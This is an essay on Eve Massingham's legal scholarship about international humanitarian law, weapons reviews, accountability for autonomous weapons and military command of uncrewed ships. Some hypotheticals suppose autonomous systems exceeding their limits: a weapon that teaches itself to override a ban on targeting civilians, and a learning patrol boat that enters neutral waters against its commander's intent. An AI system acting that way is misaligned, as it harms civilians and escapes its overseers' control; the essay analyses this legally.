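# Eve Massingham on international humanitarian law and autonomous weapons systems

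## Massingham's career and the duty to ensure respect for the law of war

Eve Massingham is an Australian lawyer who specialises in international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which limits how parties may fight a war and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. She has written on what IHL requires of autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, and of uncrewed military ships and aircraft. She generally holds that existing law covers these machines because its rules can adapt to new weapons, and that the open questions are mostly about how states can comply. She wrote much of this work with colleagues, chiefly Simon McKenzie, Rain Liivoja and Dale Stephens.

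The University of Queensland's *Dr Eve Massingham* profile outlines her career. She graduated from Duntroon, the Australian army's officer college, in 2001 as a reservist. She then practised law at the firm Freehills and worked as associate to a Federal Court judge. Since then she has worked mostly for the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement. After some years at the Australian Red Cross, she joined the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based body with a special mandate from states to promote IHL. She was its legal adviser for East Africa from 2016 to 2018 and for Southern Africa for part of 2019. She worked in its arms unit in Geneva in 2022 and 2023, and was its legal adviser for the Pacific in 2025. Late that year she returned to the Australian Red Cross, where she works now.

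Many descriptions of Massingham are out of date. Routledge's page for her book *Ensuring Respect for International Humanitarian Law* and her author profile at The Conversation both list her as a Senior Research Fellow at the University of Queensland, a position she held from September 2019 to August 2022.

At the University of Queensland, Massingham belonged to Law and the Future of War, a group funded by Australian defence research money. The group's papers, listed on the university's *Research Papers* page, cover uncrewed ships and aircraft, legal reviews of autonomous weapons, cyber operations, military use of the radio spectrum, and the biomedical enhancement of soldiers. Massingham was an author on only some of them. Tim McFarland, for instance, wrote the work on the minimum human involvement in an autonomous attack.

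### The rules an attacker must follow

Three rules of IHL come up throughout her work. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an army lorry full of ammunition that its crew has parked beside a street market.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. The lorry is a military objective, but the shoppers and stalls around it are not, so the commander must use a weapon that can be aimed specifically at the lorry. Proportionality forbids the attack if the commander expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage of destroying the lorry. Even if the attack is proportionate, the duty to take precautions requires the commander to do what is feasible to confirm that the lorry is a military objective and to spare civilians, perhaps by waiting until it drives off or by choosing a smaller warhead.

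Massingham came to autonomous weapons through these rules. In her doctoral thesis, *The obligation to respect and to ensure respect in all circumstances* (2016), she argued that a country's choice of weapons largely determines whether its soldiers can comply. Her concern about AWS was that software would judge whether a target is military or civilian, and in 2016 she thought it was still unclear whether anyone could program a computer to do that lawfully. She distinguished AWS from remotely piloted drones, where a human operator still makes the targeting decision. She did not think an AWS was likely to cause more suffering or environmental damage than the munition it carries.

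### Common Article 1

The rules above bind the attacker, but the thesis is mainly about a duty that may also bind everyone else. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 share a first article, known as Common Article 1, in which states "undertake to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions "in all circumstances". Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on targeting, repeats the undertaking.

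The duty to "respect" the law is fairly clear. A state must carry out its own obligations in good faith by teaching the law to its forces, giving commanders access to legal advisers, punishing serious breaches and, if it has joined Additional Protocol I, checking the legality of new weapons under Article 36. The duty to "ensure respect" is harder to interpret. It might mean only that a government must make its own soldiers and citizens follow the law, or it might mean that a government with no part in a war must act when other states break the rules.

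The drafting records favour the narrow meaning. Massingham recounts that the ICRC put "ensure respect" into a 1948 draft in which states gave the undertaking "in the name of their peoples". A conference in Stockholm cut the latter phrase, apparently without recording why. Diplomats in Geneva the next year barely discussed the article. France's delegate took "ensure respect" to mean the same as the deleted words, and the Norwegian and American delegates spoke of applying the article to the population as a whole. Italy's delegate warned that "ensure respect" was either redundant or a new concept in international law.

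Three years later the ICRC claimed much more in a published commentary, writing that if one state fails in its obligations, the others "may, and should, endeavour to bring it back to an attitude of respect". In later volumes it went further and called on states to do everything in their power to see the Conventions applied universally.

The Dutch jurist Frits Kalshoven examined the records in 1999 and found no sign that the delegates had intended this. According to Scobbie (2021), in *Respect and Ensure Respect*, Kalshoven accepted a legal duty concerning a state's own nationals, but only a moral one concerning the conduct of other states. Carlo Focarelli reached a similar view in 2010, arguing that if the article obliged every state to secure compliance by every other, each violation would put some 193 states in breach at once, and that no state behaves as though this were so.

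The International Court of Justice took the ICRC's side in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel built in occupied Palestinian territory. It held that every party to the Fourth Geneva Convention must ensure compliance, "whether or not it is a party to a specific conflict". Judge Kooijmans, citing Kalshoven, declined to support the finding because the court gave almost no reasoning for it. He also could not see what a state was supposed to do beyond making diplomatic protests.

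Scobbie thinks opinion has since shifted towards the wide reading, and cites the ICRC's new commentary of 2016 and the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013. The treaty seems weaker evidence than Scobbie suggests. Its preamble mentions ensuring respect, but its binding ban applies only where a state knows, when it authorises a transfer, that the arms would be used for genocide, war crimes or similar acts. States that negotiate such a narrow rule may well doubt that a much broader one already binds them.

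Scobbie also relies on a 2016 expert opinion that Théo Boutruche and Marco Sassòli wrote for the Norwegian Refugee Council. The opinion is more useful because it separates a state's duty not to encourage or assist another's violations from its duty to take positive steps to stop them where due diligence makes that possible. Most of the disagreement, including Kooijmans's complaint, is over the positive steps.

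Governments have said little in public. *Military Partners and the Obligation to “Ensure Respect” for IHL* (2021), a Lieber Institute article by Massingham and Dale Stephens, a law professor at Adelaide, reports that some governments object to the wide reading because they fear a duty to act every time anyone violates IHL. The article does not name them. When Massingham asked the Australian Defence Force for its view, an officer replied in January 2016 that its doctrine did not cite Common Article 1 as a specific obligation, but that the force complied with it.

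### Massingham's answer

Massingham agrees with the ICRC that a legal duty exists, but her version of it is modest enough to be believable. The rules for interpreting treaties give more weight to states' later practice than to drafting history, which is only a supplementary aid, so she looks for later practice. She cites a 1968 human rights conference in Tehran, attended by 84 states, which declared that states sometimes fail to appreciate their responsibility to make others respect humanitarian rules. She also cites the ICRC's repeated appeals to all parties to the Conventions during the Iran–Iraq war, and adopts one scholar's account that states rarely criticized these appeals.

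How much this proves is debatable. Subsequent practice counts in treaty interpretation when it establishes that the parties agree, and silence after an ICRC appeal is weak evidence of agreement. Massingham acknowledges that most official uses of the phrase address the warring parties. She also repeats Sassòli's statement that lawyers "unanimously" read the article as covering violations by other states, although the same chapter discusses two prominent scholars who do not read it that way.

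Her account of what the duty contains is stronger. She treats it as a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to make a reasonable effort given its capacity and its influence over the offender. She bases this on the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia. The court said that states must use all means reasonably available to prevent genocide but need not succeed, and that their capacity depends on factors such as geographical distance and the strength of political links. It also said that it was not setting a rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent something. Massingham acknowledges this caution but still applies the standard by analogy.

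This deals with Focarelli's 193 breaches, because if the duty is one of effort, a distant state that does the little it can is not in breach when the violation continues. On her account, such a state might only have to support a United Nations resolution calling for compliance. The same idea came up years later at a press briefing she gave for the ICRC in the Pacific. The Fiji Times' *Respect for international humanitarian law* reports that the briefing included a question about Fiji's approach to a resolution on a truce in Gaza, and that the answer was that Fiji, like all states, has a role in ensuring respect. A major arms supplier would owe much more than a distant state. However, no state may use the article as a licence for military intervention, which the UN Charter's rules on force still govern.

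Focarelli's other objection, that the article is too indeterminate, is harder to rebut. Massingham reasonably replies that courts rarely find an international obligation too vague to be law. But a legally binding duty can still give a foreign ministry very little guidance in a particular situation.

In her thesis, Massingham applies this analysis to Australia and judges its record poor. In her view, Australia undermined Common Article 1 in its approach to banning cluster munitions, where it worried about operating alongside American forces, and in its reluctance to support a ban on nuclear weapons. It ignored the article in its work on the Arms Trade Treaty, where it tried to lead, and on new weapons technologies. She thought Australia, as a well-resourced middle power, could do better and should frame its weapons policy around the duty.

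Her position looks narrower five years later. In the 2021 article, Stephens and Massingham concede that the meaning of Common Article 1 "is not settled", although they still hold that it creates some legal obligation. On whether it requires a state to correct its partners, they say that it principally concerns a state's internal obligations and influences others "very indirectly", through efforts to make allied forces' legal positions compatible. The thesis sets out a much stronger duty, under which an influential state must use its influence. The later article is co-written and deals with coalition operations, so the difference may not mean that Massingham changed her mind. The thesis remains the better source to cite for her support of a strong duty.

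### The 2020 book

Massingham had discussed the thesis with Annabel McConnachie, a colleague from the Australian Red Cross, while working on it, and the two later edited *Ensuring Respect for International Humanitarian Law*, which Routledge published in August 2020. They asked specialists to look at what states do rather than argue further about what the drafters meant. In an article of the same name introducing the book, Massingham and McConnachie (2020) explain that they wanted to see which diplomatic, economic and political tools states use, and whether states think the law requires them to.

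The book has seventeen chapters. After an introduction and a survey of the Conventions, most cover one field each, including diplomacy, private companies, targeting, detention, counter-terrorism law and foreign fighters. Kenneth Wyne Mutuma's chapter is a case study of what Kenya and Uganda could do about violations in South Sudan. Like Massingham, Mutuma measures the duty by effort, not outcome. Hitoshi Nasu's chapter covers artificial intelligence, including weapons reviews and export controls, according to the University of Exeter's *Prof Hitoshi Nasu contributes chapter on artificial intelligence and international humanitarian law*.

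The abstract of Massingham's own chapter, *Weapons and the obligation to ensure respect for IHL*, stresses advocacy. It says states can lead by defending the rules against weapons that strike indiscriminately, cause unnecessary suffering or do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. In a review titled *The Disrespect Is Real Around Here*, Hindi (2021), a Palestinian specialist in IHL, highlights her recommendations that states press for legal reviews of weapons and keep strict controls on their export and import. Scobbie notes that she also raises the possibility of litigation.

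In the closing chapter, on emerging themes, Massingham and McConnachie place the measures their contributors found along a spectrum. At one end are measures a state takes alone and mostly at home, such as passing legislation and training its forces. Further along, states act together to build up the law. At the far end are measures open only to a state with direct influence over a warring party, from quiet persuasion to sanctions. The editors do not think anyone can write a definitive list of the steps the duty requires. Instead, they ask states to stay engaged and respond to events.

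Hindi, who has tried to get governments to issue even a public statement about violations in Palestine, admired the book but found clear guidance for states in only some chapters. Hindi also disputes the assumption in this literature that a state close to the offender will feel the duty most. In Hindi's experience the reverse can happen, because governments make a political calculation. That is a serious problem for any standard based on influence, since the states with the most influence over an offender are often its friends. The method also has a weakness, because states would train soldiers and pass laws anyway. A long catalogue of such measures shows what states can do, but not that they believe Common Article 1 compels them to do it.

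### An autonomous weapon supplied to an ally

The competing readings differ most clearly in a case like this. A state sells an autonomous weapons system that finds and destroys armoured vehicles to an ally that is at war. Some months later, reliable reports arrive that the weapon is also hitting buses and tractors.

On Kalshoven's reading, Common Article 1 places no legal duty on the supplier here, but other law might. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a state is responsible for helping another commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances. The Arms Trade Treaty forbids the transfer if the supplier knows that the ally would use the weapon for the listed crimes. But the supplier may honestly not have known this at the time of the sale. The treaty's list also refers to attacks "directed against" civilians, which does not obviously cover an attack by a machine that mistakes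 a bus for a troop carrier.

The wide reading matters most after delivery. Once the reports are credible, the supplier must at least stop contributing to the violations, which could mean withholding ammunition and spare parts. It must also use its considerable influence over the ally. The ICRC's *Fighting together and international humanitarian law* (2017) holds that states which train or equip a warring party have a greater responsibility because they are in a unique position to affect its behaviour. That position is probably stronger with an AWS than with rifles or shells, because the supplier may control the software and hold test results that show where target recognition fails. Due diligence would then plausibly require it to share those results, ask for records of strikes, correct the fault, and suspend support if the ally refused to cooperate. A supplier that did this would not be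 in breach even if the violations continued, but on Boutruche and Sassòli's view, one that ignored them would be in breach, separately from anything the ally had done.

Suppose too that the ally never joined Additional Protocol I, and so has no treaty duty to review the weapon under Article 36. Stephens and Massingham write that the duty to ensure respect does not bind a state to treaties it has not ratified. As a matter of policy, the supplier could still make a review a condition of sale. The principle of distinction binds the ally regardless, because it is customary law.

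If anyone enforced the duty, it would probably be domestic courts. Scobbie compares two English cases that suggest how a claim might fare. In 2009 the Palestinian organisation Al Haq challenged British policy towards Israel, including arms exports, after Operation Cast Lead in Gaza. It lost because the judges would not tell the government what foreign policy to follow. Ten years later the Campaign Against Arms Trade argued only that ministers had licensed exports to Saudi Arabia without properly considering Saudi Arabia's past conduct, and the court ordered ministers to retake the decisions. Someone challenging the sale of the AWS would do better to argue that the minister ignored the weapon's strike record than to ask a judge to condemn the ally.

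## Weapons reviews and responsibility for unlawful attacks

A state that has joined Additional Protocol I must check whether an autonomous weapon is lawful before its forces use it. Massingham argues that the records of this check could help a court decide who is to blame if the weapon kills civilians.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". If its use would be unlawful in all circumstances, the state may not field the weapon. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that if its use would be unlawful only in some circumstances, the reviewer must attach restrictions. For instance, a reviewer might approve an autonomous incendiary weapon only for use against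 structures and empty vehicles. The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. A state that buys a weapon must carry out its own review, whatever the seller says about the weapon's legality.

States may organise weapons reviews as they like. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel hold reviews even though they have not joined. The American government describes its reviews as policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law. Buchan thinks Common Article 1 separately requires a review, though a narrower one that can wait until just before a weapon enters service.

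Damian Copeland, a colonel who works on international law in the Australian Defence Force, describes the traditional review in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). The reviewer first decides whether the item needs a review, then checks it against any specific bans, and then against the general bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. National policy may add further limits. The reviewer does not normally consider distinction, proportionality or precautions, because commanders apply those rules to each attack. This division of labour works for a rifle, but the software in an AWS helps choose targets, so the reviewer has to test how well it does so.

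### The argument of *Testing Knowledge*

In *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial*, Massingham and McKenzie summarise their 2021 book chapter *Testing Knowledge*. They start from the premise that no treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons systems, so the general law applies and holds people responsible. They ask whether human operators can use a system lawfully, and reject the idea that anyone can outsource responsibility to a machine.

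Their next premise concerns the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and other international crimes. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, generally requires proof of intent and knowledge. McDougall (2019) sets out the test in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court interpreted this awareness as "virtual certainty" in its judgment on the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. Recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not enough. To prove the war crime of attacking civilians, a prosecutor must show that the accused intentionally directed an attack, intended civilians to be its object and knew that they were civilians.

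Massingham and McKenzie imagine an AWS that teaches itself to override a prohibition on targeting civilians. Its user launches an attack without being virtually certain that the system will strike civilians. They think it would be very difficult to prosecute anyone in such a case, a problem that critics of AWS call the accountability gap. A person who deliberately designs or uses an AWS to attack civilians still commits a war crime.

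A trial would therefore turn on what the accused knew about the weapon, and a review produces that kind of information. Massingham and McKenzie want the record to include:

- the failure rate, with the range and effects that a review of any weapon would cover
- the data that developers used to program or train the system
- how predictable the system is
- any evidence of self-learning
- how the armed forces distributed this information, and to whom.

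The record of what the army told each level of command matters most at trial, because a test report in a ministry's files does not prove what a captain knew or intended. Massingham and McKenzie accept that not every user needs the full report. The right amount of detail depends on the weapon, the risk and the intended use. But if the army documents what it passed on, investigators can establish what the person who launched the attack knew. The record may be evidence that the person intended the result, or that they acted in good faith.

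I think of this as a solution to a problem of proof, which leaves the legal threshold where it was.

If a complete record shows that a commander knew only of a risk, the ICC should acquit. Massingham and McKenzie acknowledge that the drafters of the Rome Statute made a policy choice to exclude recklessness. McDougall adds that states could amend international criminal law if they dislike the result, and that the gap in criminal responsibility therefore cannot settle whether to ban or restrict AWS.

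### Two hypothetical commanders

A hypothetical army has an autonomous weapon that targets military vehicles. Commander A has read the misidentification rate of 2% given in the weapon's review, while Commander B has read that the system cannot recognise ambulances.

A's figure is ambiguous. It might mean that two in every hundred vehicles the system attacks are civilian. In that case, A knew that any single strike had a one-in-fifty chance of hitting civilians, which is far from virtual certainty. Over 200 strikes, if the errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, so A can be almost sure that the campaign will hit one. Even so, a conviction for attacking civilians seems unlikely, because A does not intend civilians to be the object of any attack, and any army that fires enough shells also knows that some will go astray.

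Alternatively, the system might mistake two in every hundred civilian vehicles it detects for military ones. On a road with 500 civilian vehicles and ten tanks, it would attack about ten civilian vehicles. A commander who knew about the traffic would struggle to claim good faith. The record therefore needs to include how testers measured the failure rate.

B's liability depends on where B sends the weapon. In open desert with no ambulances, the defect may not matter. If B sends it down a road where ambulances are collecting the wounded, knowing that it attacks any vehicle of that size, B is close to virtual certainty that it will attack them. McDougall discusses a similar case, in which an operator uses a system in a crowded area despite knowing that it cannot reliably tell who is taking part in the fighting. McDougall sees a good chance of holding that operator responsible for wilful killing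 or murder. If B only suspects that ambulances are nearby, B is reckless, and the ICC would probably acquit.

Earlier accidents could change the outcome for either commander. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that a user could have criminal intent if the system had already struck unintended targets. An army should therefore add accident reports to the record and send them to commanders. If responsibility depends on what commanders knew, however, they have a reason not to read the reports, and delivering a report does not prove that the commander read it. An army could reduce this problem by making commanders confirm the weapon's known limits before each launch.

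Some courts have set a lower threshold. Gaeta notes that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia seems to have required intent only for the attack itself and accepted recklessness about whether the victims were civilians. A's decision to take a 2% risk could matter in such a court, and the review would help show whether the risk was reasonable. McDougall is not sure that prosecutors could prove recklessness either, since a reasonable person might have used the same system.

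Military commanders can also be guilty at the ICC if they "should have known" about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias suggested in 2020 that this doctrine could cover autonomous cyber weapons. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that the doctrine requires a human subordinate who has committed a complete crime. A machine has no guilty mind, and if its operator also lacked intent, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Spadaro's reading fits the existing doctrine better, so command responsibility leaves most of the responsibility gap open.

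### Secret reviews and changing software

Even a good review record helps a court only if the court can obtain it. States usually keep reviews confidential for security reasons, and an ICC prosecutor might have to ask the accused's own government for the file. Military police and courts martial could probably get it more easily. Massingham and McKenzie's proposal may therefore be more useful to an army willing to investigate itself than to an international court.

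A review can also go out of date. Buchan points out that developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so good test results may be partly due to luck. A system may behave unpredictably in surroundings its training data did not cover, or learn unlawful behaviour after its approval. An enemy might also alter a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. If technical experts cannot resolve these doubts, Buchan says, the reviewer may have to confine the system to predictable environments, require constant human control, or reject it.

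Copeland's doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, proposes adding a "functional review" to the traditional steps of a legal review. The reviewer identifies each targeting task the software performs, the rules that govern it and the standard of compliance it must meet. Testers then run the system through realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. The reviewer also decides how much human control the system needs and confirms who is responsible for it. For Commander A's weapon, a functional review would replace a single 2% figure with results for particular kinds of road and traffic.

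Copeland would also spread the review over the weapon's life. Lawyers would advise the designers at the start, decide on legality before the weapon enters combat, and monitor it in service. The Australian Defence Force included the functional step in its revised review guide, and Copeland wrote in March 2024 that the force would test the step over the next one to two years.

Buchan disagrees about continuous review, arguing that Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require a new review, but altering defensive software so that it attacks enemy networks would. This may well be the better reading of the treaty, but Copeland's approach is more useful in a criminal trial because the court needs to know what the commander understood about the software in use on the day of the attack.

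War may leave little time for either approach. In *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, published by the Lieber Institute in November 2025, the American military lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks, and sensors that then stop recognising them. Troops might need new software within hours. Under US Army rules, a modification that substantially changes a weapon's intended use or effects requires a new legal opinion, normally from one central office. McKee and Colclough suggest letting legal advisers in the field do preliminary reviews, or letting regional commands approve changes to a system that headquarters has already reviewed. Buchan doubts that advisers on the battlefield will always have the expertise to assess AI, so the second option looks safer. Whoever approves an update should also log which units received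 it, to preserve the evidence that Massingham and McKenzie want.

### Whether the state is responsible

A state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime. This requires showing that the conduct counts as the state's own (attribution) and that it breached one of the state's obligations. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces".

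Massingham and Stephens (2022), in *Autonomous Systems, Private Actors, Outer Space and War*, examine how these rules apply to autonomous systems and find it "not clear how State responsibility would work" when a state uses an AWS. They see the connection between human and machine as one of the difficulties. They object to the scholar Thompson Chengeta's description of an AWS that ends up violating protected rights, because it seems to make the machine the violator instead of its user.

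Gaeta has no doubt that an attack launched by a state's armed forces is attributable to the state, whatever weapon they use, because armed forces are organs of the state. The international lawyer Boutin argued in 2023 that when nobody can intervene after launch, the link between human conduct and the breach is too weak for ordinary attribution, and proposed treating the system as if it acted under the state's direction and control. Gaeta replies that the rules of attribution do not require proof that a person's conduct caused the breach. Boutin accepts attribution for systems that an operator can override, based on the decision to authorise them, and Gaeta sees no reason why the same decision should not suffice for a fully autonomous weapon.

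Gaeta's argument is more convincing. Massingham's work with McKenzie also supports it. If people remain responsible for the weapons they use, a soldier who launches an AWS has acted, and the state has acted through the soldier. McDougall had also found no convincing case that AWS raise unique problems for state responsibility, which does not depend on proof of intent.

It remains uncertain when a malfunction breaches the law. Some scholars think the targeting rules implicitly excuse an honest and reasonable mistake. Gaeta thinks many of these rules, including the ban on attacking civilians, do not. If mistakes can excuse a state, its weapons review becomes important again as evidence of whether relying on the system was reasonable.

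### A malfunction in outer space

Attribution is a more serious problem in space. Suppose a company's autonomous satellite malfunctions and rams another country's military satellite. Normally, a private group's conduct counts as a state's own use of force only if the state had "effective control" over it. The International Court of Justice set that demanding test in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. But Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for "national activities" in space, including those of private companies.

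Massingham and Stephens think this makes sense for ordinary accidents, because it encourages states to supervise companies carefully. But if it were applied literally to the use of force, a programming error could put a state in breach of the UN Charter, or start an armed conflict, without the government's knowledge. They find a possible solution in the ICRC's 2016 commentary, under which the law of armed conflict does not apply to situations that result from a mistake. However, they are unsure what counts as a mistake if the state never required a failsafe, and they found no state practice on the question. They advise states to assess autonomous craft closely before launch, even where Article 36 does not formally apply.

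Under the later Woomera Manual, an expert manual on military activities in space, the Article VI principle does not extend as far as the literal reading suggests on questions of force or armed attack, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Woomera Manual and Military Space Activities and Operations*. This is sensible, since a state can be responsible for a collision without having attacked anyone. However, the manual does not bind states, and a government that has just lost a military satellite may not accept that the collision was an accident.

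The most practical of Massingham and Stephens's three proposals is stronger domestic law on deploying autonomous devices, particularly in space. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorise and supervise private space activities, so a government could make testing and failsafes conditions of a launch licence. Domestic law could also punish reckless conduct that the ICC cannot prosecute. The proposal's main weakness is that companies may move to countries with looser rules.

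They also recommend military diplomacy, in which armed forces agree on how to interpret each other's intentions and set up safe zones for autonomous systems. This could stop a malfunction from escalating into a war, though rivals may find it hardest to agree when they most need to. Such diplomacy would also do little to compensate anyone for the damage.

Massingham and Stephens's least developed idea is collective or "team" responsibility, which would exist alongside state responsibility and criminal law and deal with errors without blaming individuals. This has some appeal when an accident results from many small decisions by programmers, testers, reviewers and commanders. But state responsibility is already collective, and their summary does not specify who would belong to the team or what it would owe the victims. Without duties to investigate, repair the fault and pay compensation, team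 responsibility could let everyone involved avoid blame.

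## When an uncrewed ship or aircraft is under military command

International law gives the right to fight at sea and in the air to warships and military aircraft, and a craft has neither status unless a member of the armed forces commands it. Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja have tried to work out what this rule requires of a craft that steers itself, and their answer allows a lot of autonomy.

### The command requirement

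Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to belong to a state's armed forces and carry external marks of its nationality. It must also be "under the command of an officer duly commissioned" by the government and "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". No treaty defines military aircraft, so lawyers rely on custom as set out in the 1923 Hague Rules of Aerial Warfare. Article XIV of those rules accepts a commander who is "duly commissioned or enlisted", so a sergeant could command a military aircraft but not a warship.

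The status matters because it carries belligerent rights. *The Warship's Remote Operator* (Cheema and Sarandinaki, 2024) lists strikes, boarding and seizing other ships, laying mines, amphibious operations and blockades. A naval vessel under a civilian master is an auxiliary, which may refuel warships but not fight. In their 2020 blog post *Command in the Age of Autonomy*, Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja conclude that a craft stops being a warship or military aircraft if it is so autonomous that no member of the armed forces commands it.

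Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, think uncrewed vessels are unlikely to qualify as warships but that navies may still be able to use them lawfully. A navy could try to treat a small armed drone like a torpedo, which has no commanding officer, and class it as equipment of the ship that launched it. This would be much less plausible for Sea Hunter, a 40-metre American prototype that sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back without a crew in 2019. The command requirement therefore matters most for large craft that operate alone.

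Command is the authority to give orders, and the responsibility for those given and those that should have been given. Control concerns who or what is directing the machine at a given moment. A captain asleep in a cabin still commands the ship while a junior officer controls it. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on control over selecting and attacking targets.

The University of Queensland's *Uncrewed military platforms* explains that the crew requirement is also separate. A vessel with a commander but no crew might still fail to meet Article 29.

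### From an open question to the commander's intent

In a 2020 post, Massingham and colleagues found that armed forces had widened their definitions of military aircraft without explaining why. Australia, New Zealand and Denmark included "preprogrammed" or "automated" aircraft, with no apparent limit on how autonomous they could be. Under a 2013 expert manual on air and missile warfare, aircraft preprogrammed by a crew under military discipline also qualified. Yet the Australian Defence Force also said command is a human function that machines cannot perform. Public naval doctrine had not extended the definition of a warship in the same way. Massingham and colleagues asked states to say when a highly autonomous craft remains under command, but did not answer the question themselves.

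In *The Legal Requirement for Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms* (2022), Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie use the method in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to work out when an uncrewed ship or aircraft is under military command. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers later practice and, as a secondary aid, drafting history, as Massingham did with Common Article 1.

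The ordinary meaning of "command" does not determine whether an uncrewed ship or aircraft is under military command, because militaries understand the word differently. The article concludes from American, Dutch, French and NATO doctrine that a commander need not make every decision and can be somewhat removed from the action, though this does not mean that any distance is acceptable.

The article also finds context and purpose inconclusive. This is unsurprising because the other items in Article 29, such as the flag and the service list, link a ship to a state but don't indicate how closely anyone must supervise it.

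The drafting history is more helpful. Governments once licensed privateers, privately owned ships that attacked enemy vessels and often escaped official control. The Paris Declaration of 1856 abolished privateering. In 1907 the seventh Hague Convention set conditions for converting merchant ships into warships, including a commissioned commander and military discipline. Crawford, writing in the *International Journal of Naval History*, finds the same definition in the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, and Article 29 repeats it with small changes. The drafters wanted to keep private ships from waging war on their own account and had little reason to consider how many of a ship's decisions its officer had to oversee.

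Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie conclude from this history and later state practice that a commander need not directly oversee every decision. Their test is whether the system is "fulfilling the intent of the commander".

The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The second half is closer to a proposal, since a rule against private warships does not by itself make intent the test. State practice is also limited. The 2020 post collected definitions from a few states, and these concerned aircraft. The US Navy's handbook of March 2022 says that neither a warship's commanding officer nor its crew need be on board. But the United States has not joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea, as Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* notes, so American practice is better evidence of customary law than of what the treaty's parties have agreed.

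### Three patrol boats

Suppose a navy gives a lieutenant on shore command of three uncrewed patrol boats. The lieutenant orders each boat to watch the approaches to a port and fire on any enemy missile boat that comes near.

A sailor steers the first boat from a console. According to the 2020 post, this case poses no great difficulty because the operator controls what the boat does, however far away they are.

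The second boat follows a program that fixes its route and its response to each type of contact. Massingham and colleagues think this boat is arguably under military command too, provided that personnel under military discipline wrote the program and the boat does only what the program allows. The commentary to the 2013 manual has a similar condition for aircraft. Read literally, the condition could disqualify any craft whose software came from a contractor. It would be more sensible to ask who set the mission's instructions and who accepted the software into service.

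The third boat learns at sea. After two weeks it has learned that missile boats leave harbour at dusk behind the fishing fleet, so it moves its patrol line closer to the fishing grounds. The lieutenant never ordered this but would be pleased. A week later it finds that it can intercept more missile boats by waiting inside a neutral neighbour's territorial waters. Doing so fits the wording of the order but violates the neighbour's neutrality, and no competent lieutenant would have intended it.

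In 2020 the three colleagues asked whether it would be enough for a member of the armed forces to supervise the learning. Under the 2022 test, supervision seems to be only evidence. Only the first change fulfils the commander's intent.

But it would be strange if the third boat stopped being a warship when it entered neutral waters and became one again when it left. Other ships could not tell whether it was a warship at any given time. A crewed warship whose captain makes the same mistake breaks the law but remains a warship. The test works better if a navy applies it before the boat sails, by asking whether the lieutenant can reasonably expect the boat to carry out the order within its limits.

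This requires some predictability, though not of every movement. *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) quotes British doctrine from 2017, which expected an autonomous aircraft's overall activity to be predictable even if its individual actions might not be. Commanders accept much the same from human subordinates. However, compliance with the legal limits must be predictable. The lieutenant does not need to know which of fifty patrol lines the boat will choose, but does need good reason to believe that none of them enters neutral waters. Engineers could provide that assurance by excluding those waters in software that the boat cannot alter. If the boat can revise its own limits, the lieutenant has no such assurance, and it is hard to see how the boat's actions could count as carrying out the lieutenant's intent.

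Another weakness of the test is that a vague intent is easier to fulfil. An order to "keep the port clear" covers almost anything. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) considers a possible remedy, in which people authorise a system's actions in advance when events will move too fast or too slowly for live supervision. Under such a directive, the lieutenant would have to write down the neutral boundary before launch. The directive would also need a default for situations nobody foresaw, such as stopping and calling for instructions.

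### Stricter readings

Takeo Imura, a legal adviser to Japan's navy, would not count the third boat as a warship, and perhaps not the second. In *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, Imura accepts a vessel as a warship if a person operates it remotely, or monitors it and can veto its decisions. A vessel that makes decisions without human involvement does not qualify, because a commander must be aware of the operations under their command, and Imura doubts that a commander could reasonably foresee what such a system would do.

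This objection has some force. Senior commanders are almost always far from the units that carry out their orders, as the 2020 post points out, but an admiral's distant ships have traditionally had captains on board, and Article 29 requires an officer in command of the ship itself. If nobody is aboard, the lieutenant ashore has to do the captain's job. Imura's distinction still seems too crude, because it puts a boat that follows a fixed program in the same category as one that rewrites its own behaviour. The commander can predict far better what the programmed boat will do.

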